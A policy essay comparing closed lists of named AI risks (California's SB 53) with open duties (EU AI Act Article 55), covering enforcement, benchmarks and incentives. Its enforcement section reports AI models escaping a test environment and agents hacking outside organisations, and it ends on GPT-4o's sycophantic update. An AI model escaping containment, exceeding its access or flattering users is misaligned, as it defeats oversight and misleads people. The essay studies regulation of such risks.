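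The EU Code follows this pattern only in part. It names four recurring risks, but signatories still choose most of the tests and decide where their risk tiers lie. Naming "cyber offence" takes much less work than specifying how to test for it, and also saves much less. It settles whether to assess cyber offence, but people must still argue for each model about what counts as a good assessment, which takes more work. California's list has the same limitation.

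Standards can become more like rules as courts decide cases, because each judgment clarifies what the standard means for later companies. This will probably be slow for AI because few cases will reach a court. The AI Office will learn a great deal from the Model Reports it receives, but other developers won't see most of what they contain and can't learn from it unless the Office publishes guidance.

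### Two kinds of error

The harm in Kaplow's model comes from a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose. A rule is under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover and over-inclusive if it covers cases it should not. Kaplow treats this mismatch as partly a matter of how detailed a law is, which is a separate choice from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. Lawmakers would settle the content in advance whether they listed three AI risks or 40, but the longer list would leave fewer gaps and cost much more to write.

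*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) explains the problems with three ways to decide when an airline pilot must retire. Regulators could ban pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and other factors. The age limit is easy to understand, but it grounds some excellent pilots and lets some dangerous ones fly. The "unreasonable risk" standard is close to what the regulator wants, but people will disagree about which pilots pose such a risk. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be laborious to use.

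Diver identifies three qualities of a rule. A transparent rule uses words that everyone in its audience understands the same way, a congruent rule fits its purpose, and an accessible rule is easy to apply. Improving one quality usually worsens another. SB 53 has much of the birthday rule's transparency and some of its poor fit with its purpose, since it most likely doesn't cover a hacker who supervises a model while the model helps attack a hospital. Article 55 is closer to the "unreasonable risk" standard. The Code's named risks can also cover too much, as when a developer has to assess manipulation for a model that is bad at persuasion.

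As a compromise, rule-makers can keep the vague standard and add a list of factors, such as the pilot's age, health and experience. Diver thinks that such lists add little transparency if they don't define the factors or specify how much weight each has. This is a fair criticism of the Code's six contributing characteristics, which have no stated weights.

A vague standard can also leave out cases that it should cover, because companies and officials can misunderstand it. In Diver's terms, a more precise text replaces errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. An AI developer that misreads Article 55 and overlooks emotional dependence leaves the same gap in practice as a legislature that never listed it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, uses a similar cost analysis and includes the misapplication of a rule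 among the costs that an agency should weigh.

Diver's other considerations support different designs for AI rules. Precise rules are especially useful for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, and a company can easily conceal a poor risk assessment. But when mistakes of coverage are very harmful, a rational regulator will prefer a flexible or an intricate rule, and missing a pandemic risk would be among the most harmful mistakes possible. Diver also observes that large groups with different values tend to agree on vague wording because it gives them less to disagree about. This helps explain why the European Parliament and 27 governments could all accept the term "systemic risk". A smaller group of experts then argued for months about what it should cover.

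Diver suggests that a researcher could measure a rule's transparency by giving the same hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must follow it and counting how often they agree. A regulator could easily try this by sending the six cases from California's definition to lawyers at each developer. If only half of them thought the definition covered the supervised hacker, the list would be less certain than it looks.

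There are reasons besides cost to choose a rule. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, considers arguments from certainty and predictability "frequently overstated" and focuses on how rules allocate power. Under SB 53, legislators decide which dangers matter, while under Article 55, developers decide first and the AI Office can object. Someone who distrusts developers might prefer the closed list even if an open duty were cheaper and covered more risks.

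### When precise rules reduce certainty

Kaplow and Diver both accept that precise rules generally make the law more predictable, and ask whether the gain is worth the cost. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precision does not always make the law more predictable. In his view, rules give more certainty when the regulated activity is simple, stable and not very lucrative, but principles tend to give more when it is complex, changing and involves large economic interests.

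According to this argument, a complex activity produces cases that no rule covers, so lawmakers add more rules, which create new gaps and inconsistencies. Companies with a lot of money at stake hire advisers to exploit these gaps and inconsistencies. Eventually nobody can be sure how the whole set of rules applies to a new case, even if each rule is clear by itself. Tax law is the familiar example. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes the complex, detailed tax legislation of common law countries as apt to be less certain than other areas of law, and calls broad rules against abuse "arguably essential" to the system.

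Research on nursing homes by Braithwaite and colleagues provides some evidence that inspectors can apply broad standards more consistently than detailed ones. Australian inspectors, who used 31 broad standards, agreed with one another more consistently than American inspectors, who used hundreds of detailed ones. The American inspectors had too many rules to check, so each chose different ones to concentrate on, which reintroduced discretion.

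AI development is complex, fast-changing and extremely lucrative, so it meets all three of Braithwaite's conditions for preferring principles. SB 53's item on crimes and cyberattacks, for example, applies only when a model acts without "meaningful" human oversight. Under a more precise test, such as whether a human approved the model's actions, a company could have an employee click "approve" on 10,000 transactions an hour and conclude that the item didn't apply. The vague word makes the result easier to predict, because almost everyone would agree that such oversight isn't meaningful. Raban, in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, likewise disputes the common belief that clear-cut rules are more predictable than terms such as "reasonableness" and "good faith".

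Still, neither argument is strong against a list as short as California's. Three items can't become as complicated as a tax code, and developers have less reason to search for loopholes when the law mostly requires disclosure. The problem would become serious if legislators added an item for every gap, or if a ban on release depended on the list. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, adds in a speech that statutes can be strict because Parliament has the democratic authority to change them when circumstances change. That defence works only if the legislature amends the law in time.

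Frequent amendment also makes the law less predictable. Muchmore (2016) argues in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* that a steady, moderate amount of uncertainty can be better than large swings. A developer can plan for a vague duty by keeping a margin of safety, but a list that changes abruptly is harder to plan for. The Code's list changed this way when its drafters made discrimination a compulsory risk, then took it off four months later.

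Braithwaite recommends a binding principle with non-binding rules underneath it, together with regular discussion between the regulator and the companies so that they come to understand the principle in the same way. This combination should give the most certainty in a complex field, and the EU has built something very close to it. Article 55 is the binding principle, the Code is a voluntary set of more detailed rules, and the signatories' taskforce provides the discussion. A developer can follow the Code with some confidence but can't defend a dangerous omission by pointing out that the Code didn't name the risk.

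The weak point of general duties is that regulators and companies need a shared understanding of what the duties require. Britain's financial regulator relied heavily on principles before the 2008 banking crisis. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted the following year that the approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. Even well-meaning developers may not share an understanding with the AI Office, since they compete with one another and the Office has only just begun to use its powers.

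### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this older literature to frontier AI. They recommend that governments begin mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how companies follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The approach should then become more rule-based over time, though they accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. They compare the principle that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

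The recommendation rests on seven assumptions: AI risks are changing quickly and experts understand them poorly; many safety practices are new; developers are best placed to improve those practices; developers' incentives don't match the public interest; regulators lack expertise and information; regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The chapter concedes that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

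The recommendation assumes that developers know the most about how to make their models safe, which is a reason to give them discretion, but also that they profit from releasing models quickly, which is a reason not to. Close oversight is supposed to resolve this conflict. Without it, a company may be able to choose the cheapest interpretation of a principle and call it compliance. The recommendation therefore does not support a government enacting an open duty and leaving developers to interpret it by themselves.

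By late 2026, some of the assumptions fit certain risks better than others. Companies have tested models for biological and cyber capabilities for several years, so legislators can name these risks with little danger of choosing the wrong ones. But Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A regulator could therefore move from principles to rules at a different speed for each risk, and for each step in assessing it. It could require every developer to test now whether its models can help with biological weapons, specify the test later, and keep a general duty to identify hazards that nobody has tested for yet. This approach is consistent with the view of Schuett and colleagues, who think the right level of detail can vary between requirements.

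Regulation can also move away from rules. Schuett and colleagues mention that US nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and became more principle-based over time. An industry with decades of operating data may need fewer instructions, because its engineers can show by other means that a plant is safe. AI regulation might eventually follow the same course if developers learn to show that a model is safe without running a fixed set of tests.

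Carey later argues that the science of general-purpose models can't yet support firm thresholds. This is consistent with starting from principles, but it also raises doubts about when, if ever, rules could replace them. Khan identifies a more practical difficulty with OpenAI's blueprint, under which a federal centre would work with the companies to develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement (RSI), using measurements the companies supply. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," Khan writes. Companies could gain the same influence wherever a regulator waits for industry practice to mature and then turns it into rules. Khan proposes that the public body publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final decision on what they contain. Binding rules should also go through public consultation each time they change, which makes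 them slower to update but harder for a few companies to rewrite in their own favour.

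## Enforcement and comparison between companies

To penalise a developer for a poor risk assessment, an authority has to prove what was wrong with it. The easiest flaw to prove is the omission of a listed risk. If a signatory of the EU Code of Practice sent the AI Office a Model Report with nothing on cyber offence, officials could find the gap just by reading the report. The Code is voluntary, so they would still need to connect the omission to Article 55 of the AI Act, but a company that promised to assess four risks and assessed only three would have little defence. California's Attorney General would have a similarly simple case against a large developer whose published framework ignored biological weapons.

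The AI Office would have to prove much more when a risk is unnamed. If a developer never assessed emotional dependence, the Office would have to show that dependence meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, that a competent developer would have foreseen it from the evidence available at the time, and that this developer failed to assess it. Article 101 also limits fines to intentional or negligent conduct. This probably adds little to the burden of proof, because missing a danger that a competent company would have noticed is close to the ordinary meaning of negligence.

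The best evidence that a risk was foreseeable may come from a company's competitors, since the AI Office receives Model Reports from every signatory. If four developers had tested for dependence, a fifth could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. However, the fifth company's engineers might never see those reports. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules would let model operators inspect the case file only through outside advisers. The draft would also let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year limitation period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help with harms that emerge slowly, such as an increase in loneliness that might take years to appear in health data.

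Foreseeability matters less when the AI Office wants a provider to fix a problem than when it wants to punish the provider. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It doesn't have to prove that the provider should have noticed the risk earlier, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. The AI Office can therefore tell a specific company to reduce a risk that the law doesn't name. This makes the general duty to identify risks easier to enforce than it looks, but only if officials find the hazard and run the evaluation themselves.

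### The AI Office since August 2026

A sequence of AI Office powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on a model and whistleblowers. These are particularly useful for unnamed risks, because users and employees may notice a harm before officials look for it.

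According to the European Commission, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with developers during the year before its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the office's approach then as very cooperative. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the formal requests in August went to about thirty companies and covered safety, transparency and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions under Article 55.

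Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests focused on how companies protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. These requests concern procedure, and a company could answer all of them well while overlooking a hazard.

A series of incidents then gave the AI Office something more specific to investigate. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI didn't submit the report the Act required. Proving that a company failed to report an incident is about as easy as proving that it left out a named risk, since officials only have to show that the incident happened and that no report arrived. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI's earlier assessment should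 have predicted the escape.

By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission told Euronews that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, responded that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply before a model reaches the market. Loss of control is one of the Code's four specified risks and both companies have signed the Code, so their duty to assess it is not in dispute, but listing the risk does not settle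 when the AI Office can act on it.

Even an order to withdraw a model has limits, because the company can say it has switched to a different one, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their promises in the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Pandit also suggested specifying what companies might have to do in response, such as restricting a model's internet access until they have solved the problem.

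In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its risk assessment in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow these requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. Most usefully, the signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

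That would require staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Radiocor cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of more than 300 incidents of AI acting out of control in July alone. Most were presumably minor, but someone has to review them to identify the serious ones.

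### What a state attorney general can prove

In the US states, the attorney general mostly compares what a company did with what it had promised to do. The Illinois law, for example, will require a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant document, have an audit done or report a critical safety incident.

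Suppose a company's framework promises a human uplift study before it releases any model above its first tier for biological weapons, and the company then releases such a model without the study. The attorney general could win by producing the framework and proving that no study took place, without having to show that the model was dangerous. But if the framework had promised only "appropriate evaluations", the company could defend almost any test it had run. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones, which is the opposite of what the legislature presumably wanted.

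The independent audits in Illinois should help a little. From 2028, an auditor with expertise in frontier models must report each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and explain each deviation. The developer must send the report to the attorney general and publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor working inside the company can discover broken promises that a state lawyer would never hear about. But the law lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company with extremely high thresholds can still pass the audit.

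A state attorney general can't use these laws against a company that ignored an unlisted danger, though ordinary consumer protection law might apply. The AI Office can raise such a danger, and it can also test the model, restrict its sale or seek a fine. The states' approach needs far less technical skill, which is an advantage for an office with many other laws to enforce.

### An open duty with fifty years of cases

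US workplace safety regulators have much more experience with this problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to follow specific standards, such as rules on guard rails, and adds a general duty to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the federal agency that enforces the Act, normally applies this duty only to hazards that no standard covers.

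A federal appeals court set out what OSHA must prove in *National Realty* (1973). A foreman had died after riding on the running board of a front-end loader, which ran off a ramp and toppled over. His employer had a policy against such rides. The court accepted that they were a recognised hazard but overturned the citation, because the government hadn't shown what else the company should have done. Lawyers now usually divide the test into four elements:

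1. A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible measure would have eliminated or materially reduced it.

The second element resembles "reasonably foreseeable" in the AI Act. OSHA can meet it by showing that either the employer or safety experts in the industry knew of the hazard, so an employer can't rely on its own ignorance. The fourth element has no direct equivalent in Article 55, but the AI Office would probably need something similar to win a contested case. To fine a developer over emotional dependence, the office would have to describe a proper assessment, perhaps a three-month study of heavy users, and show that the company could have done it.

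OSHA issues at most a few per cent of its citations under the general duty clause. Most citations never reach a judge, and those that do are often decided on whether there was a hazard or a feasible way to reduce it. In 2012 a 60-year-old man collapsed from heat on his first day of work on an Ohio roof, and later died. The commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations threw out the case against his employer in 2019. It found that OSHA had not proved that the conditions that day amounted to a hazard under the clause, or that its proposed measures would have made a material difference.

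Heat enforcement also allows a rough comparison between a specific rule and the general duty. California has had its own heat standard since the 2000s, with requirements for water, shade and rest, while federal OSHA had to rely on the general duty. The campaign group Public Citizen calculated that between 2013 and 2017, California found heat violations in about 50 times as many inspections as OSHA did nationwide under the general duty. California's climate, farms and inspection priorities must account for some of the difference, but a factor of 50 is hard to explain without the wording of the law. Violations of the specific rule are easier to prove because an inspector can see that there is no water, whereas a general duty case must show what the employer should have known and done.

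OSHA does win some difficult cases. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, OSHA cited the company under the general duty because no standard covered whales. An appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. SeaWorld's own records and precautions showed that it knew about the danger, and it already kept trainers farther from that whale, so a feasible measure existed. A developer's internal tests could be equally useful evidence for the AI Office. But a company may avoid writing down a worry it doesn't intend to act on, which is a good reason for the Code to require records of key decisions.

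The two kinds of duty can also support each other. In a 1987 case about General Dynamics, an appeals court held that following a specific standard doesn't satisfy an employer's general duty if the employer knows the standard doesn't protect its workers from a hazard. Under a similar reading of EU law, a developer that assessed all four specified risks could still breach Article 55 if it knew of a fifth.

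### Four broad categories for online platforms

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) more closely resembles the AI Act's open duty. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) summarises its four categories as illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, risks to civic discourse and elections, and harms to minors and public well-being. The categories ensure that every platform reports something about elections, but each is so broad that the platform still has to decide which risks to examine.

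The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first assessments and audits appeared together in late 2024. Each company had divided the four categories into smaller risks in its own way and rated them by its own method. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of digital rights organisations, published a review of the assessments. It found that they focused on harmful content posted by users and paid too little attention to how the platforms' own design contributes to harm. This omission is significant because Article 34 expressly mentions the design of the service and its algorithms. The review also found too little data to judge whether the platforms' measures worked, and little sign that the platforms had properly consulted the people affected.

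Some of this variation may be impossible to remove. Hacker and colleagues discuss what other researchers call a convergence problem, in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model the same systemic risk legitimately but reach incompatible results, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. Other critics in their survey ask whether a platform should assess one recommendation algorithm, its advertising system or the whole service. The audits didn't solve this, because under the Commission's audit rules, platforms supply the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so an auditor can find that a company has met a target without establishing that the target was a good one.

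The Commission has found a missing risk assessment much easier to deal with than a poor one. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings that month, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by 5 August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

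Temu, an online marketplace, had submitted an assessment. The Commission opened proceedings in October 2024 and reached a preliminary finding in July 2025 that the assessment was inaccurate, because it relied on general information about the industry instead of details of Temu's own marketplace. The Commission supported this finding with a mystery shopping exercise, which showed that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys. The Commission had to collect its own evidence about the risk before it could show that Temu's account was wrong.

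In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). One question was whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. Under the DSA, the Commission doesn't have to show that such a harm is specific to the most advanced models, which is one of the hardest things to prove under Article 55. Hacker and colleagues consider the DSA better than the AI Act at identifying systemic risk, partly because the AI Act ties the concept to frontier capabilities.

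National regulators have worked mainly on shared guidance. They sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which must publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. The first report appeared in November 2025. Such reports gradually make an open duty more specific, because a platform that omits a risk that the Board has reported will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The AI Office could publish a similar report based on the Model Reports it receives.

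### What it takes to compare two companies

Comparing the biological risk of two models requires their developers to have assessed the same risk, considered a similar threat (with the same kind of attacker, goal and resources), run similar tests and reported the results on a common scale. If any of these differs, one model may get a better result only because its developer asked an easier question.

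Anthropic published a system card, a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in August 2025. The two documents show how much a shared risk domain helps readers compare companies.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A CBRN threshold, with most of the testing on biology | A combined biological and chemical threshold |
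| Threat | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, makes and uses a weapon | Someone with a basic relevant background makes a known biological or chemical threat |
| One of the main tests | Volunteers plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model | The model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures |
| Scale | The score with the model divided by the score without it | The model's score compared with those of 12 experts |

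The first row comes largely from the named risk. The second rows look alike but use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold compared the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's control group used the internet as it was in 2025. The tests also measured different things. Anthropic's volunteers scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it, while OpenAI used an expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold for its laboratory questions. Neither figure can be converted into the other, because a model might be excellent at finding a mistake in a procedure and still give a beginner a bad plan.

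Readers can still use the reports to compare the companies' decisions. Both companies concluded that they couldn't rule out dangerous capability, and both added stronger safeguards as a precaution. But the reports don't show which model was more dangerous or which company was more cautious, and the Code doesn't solve this problem. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories write their own risk scenarios and can evaluate a model with question sets, benchmarks or red teaming. They also choose their own risk tiers, so two companies could both report "tier 2" and mean different things.

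Bank stress tests show how a regulator could make companies' results comparable. The European Banking Authority gives every participating bank the same hypothetical recession and publishes the effect on each bank's capital as a percentage. The banks use their own models to project their losses, so they keep some discretion, but everyone knows which scenario they used. A regulator could similarly standardize tests of biological risk by specifying the volunteers' education, the time they have, a harmless organism to work with and a control group that uses only the internet. Every developer would then report how many more people completed the task with its model than in the control group.

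A shared test has drawbacks. If the regulator publishes it in detail, companies can train their models on it. If the regulator keeps it secret, outsiders have to trust the results. The test may also fall behind the science, and a company that could run a better one would have less reason to do so. A reasonable compromise is to require a common test as a minimum and let developers add their own. The AI Office could also compare two companies' models without any change to the Code, by using its power under Article 92 to run the same test on both. It would need grounds for evaluating both models, and more staff.

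### Named risks and poor assessments

A closed list makes it easy to prove that a company left out a listed risk, as supporters argue. But large developers already test for biological and cyber risks and are unlikely to leave them out, so a list is mostly useful against newcomers and careless companies.

A more likely dispute concerns an assessment that exists but is weak. Suppose a developer tests its model for cyber offence with the safeguards on, and the model refuses most of the tasks. Or suppose the developer gives the model one attempt at each task when a real attacker could make a thousand. Either way, the scores are low, the model stays below the company's first tier, and the Model Report contains a long chapter on cyber offence with nothing obviously missing.

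Kyrychenko and colleagues quote the Code's requirement of "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", which gives the AI Office a way to object. But the Office would have to prove what the state of the art was when the company ran the test, and explain what a better test would have involved. OSHA failed to meet much the same burden in *National Realty*. Specifying a risk settles whether the developer had to look for it, but how thoroughly it had to look still depends on a standard.

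California's Attorney General has fewer grounds for action because SB 53 sets no minimum quality for a test. The state would have to show that the company had broken its own framework or made a materially false or misleading statement about the risk. If the framework openly described a test consisting of a single attempt with the safeguards on, the company could have complied in full. The federal minimum requirements proposed in the FRONTIER Act would let an authority challenge a threshold that was far too high even if the company had followed its own framework.

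## How lists direct attention and miss new hazards

A developer with four named risks to assess may come to believe that there are few others. Psychologists have studied a similar effect since the 1970s. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a chart whose branches are the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students had to divide 100 failed starts among the branches.

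Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. The experimenters warned everyone in the instructions that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Anyone who noticed that the ignition was missing, for example, should have moved its share to "all other problems". The experimenters calculated the correct share for that category by adding what people with the full tree had given to the missing branches and to "other". They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

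| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which is slightly harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. The groups were small, but expertise seems to have helped. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged cars less likely to fail at all. A short list could therefore make the unlisted risks look smaller and the whole model look safer.

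Later experiments mostly support the finding. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the effect arose because people trusted the chart to be complete, and found that this explained none of it. The main cause was availability, the tendency to judge something less likely when examples don't come to mind easily. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't correct fully for the missing branches.

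The same study found that people who had to think of many further causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to think of only a few. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. This could be a problem for open duties, because a safety team that struggles through a long brainstorming session might likewise conclude that little is left to find. But the effect was mainly on people with less knowledge, because the experts relied on the causes they recalled and not on how hard it was to recall them.

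The effect is weaker in some realistic settings. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, asked 32 experienced search-and-rescue planners to estimate how likely it was that a fictional lost hunter was inside the marked search area or somewhere else. Half of them then considered five ways he could have left the area, and their average estimate for "somewhere else" rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five places inside the area, and their estimate for "somewhere else" fell from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect individually, though the more experienced ones were no less likely to show it. Even a small error can matter because, according to Hill, the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone is that the person has left the search area and the planners extend it too late.

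This research supports the way the EU Code of Practice describes its open search. The Code's examples, such as public mental health and concentration of power, remind people what "other risks" might include, as Hill's five exits did. SB 53 has no category for other risks. However, the experiments measured estimates of probability, and a company could think unlisted dangers unlikely but still look for them.

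Discussing a danger also makes it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues report that leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, soon regretted publicly mentioning its remote risks, because speculation grew regardless of the evidence. Legislators who name a risk may therefore draw more attention to it than it deserves.

### Where the testing budget goes

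Even a team that judges every risk correctly may have reasons to spend its time on the listed ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) provides the standard economic model. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker therefore moves hours to it from the others. In their example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, and the teachers may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test can't measure.

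For AI, listed risks correspond to the tested skills and unlisted risks to curiosity. Suppose a developer divides 100 weeks of testing between *L* weeks on listed risks and *U* weeks on unlisted ones, and prevents 4√*L* + 3√*U* units of harm, where the units are arbitrary. The square roots mean that four times as much testing of either kind prevents only twice as much harm, since testers find the obvious problems first.

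| Weeks on listed risks | Weeks on unlisted risks | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 156 | 0 | 50 |

The best use of 100 weeks is the 64–36 split. If the law penalises only gaps in the listed assessments, and the company cares only about avoiding penalties, it spends all 100 weeks on them and prevents a fifth less harm. Spending ten of those weeks on open searching recovers most of that loss, which suggests that a hybrid law could achieve a lot by protecting even a small budget for unlisted risks. But the formula assumes that even small budgets prevent a lot of harm. If testers need months to understand an unfamiliar hazard, they might find nothing in ten weeks.

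The last row gives the best argument for a list. If the law makes the company test more overall, 156 weeks spent only on listed risks prevent as much harm as 100 weeks split ideally. A list therefore does the most damage when it only moves existing testers from other work to the listed risks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that strong rewards for a measurable task become less desirable as competing tasks become harder to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. A regulator could hardly stop penalising developers that fail to assess biological weapons risks, but the article also suggests an easier remedy, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. A developer could have one team run the required tests and another, with its own budget, look for unexpected hazards.

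### What public benchmarks covered in 2025

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in well-known benchmarks were relevant to the risks in the Code. They reviewed technical documents from five large developers, then chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies of a model that can contribute to systemic risk. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with these 22 categories, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with the experts'. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts' labels closely enough that the researchers used it to label the rest.

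| Category | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting false information as fact | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.3% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI models, and conflict with them.

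The large figures call for some caution. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, supplies 115,700 of the questions, which matches the size of the full MMLU download. Nearly 100,000 items in that download are practice questions from other tests, and developers don't use them for scoring. The small figures are also less alarming than they look. Prandi and colleagues found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used a biological test from SecureBio, but the six benchmarks don't include it. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. They conclude only that the standard public tests can't provide enough evidence of compliance by themselves.

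The study is better evidence for Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about measurable tasks than for any claim about the wording of laws. It doesn't show that legal lists crowd out other risks. Bias had over 3,000 times as many questions as CBRN capabilities, even though the Code's drafters had taken discrimination off the compulsory list and left CBRN on it. These benchmarks mostly predate the Code, and they cover problems that fit into short questions with known answers. Such questions can easily test whether a model gets a fact wrong, but not whether it would hide its actions from a supervisor for three days.

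Some of the empty categories already had public tests elsewhere. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself, and OpenAI published PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce AI research. That October Anthropic released Petri, a more open-ended tool that has one model hold long simulated conversations with another and flags deception, flattery, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Tools like this make it easier to look for unlisted problems, although someone still has to describe the behaviour to flag.

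### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

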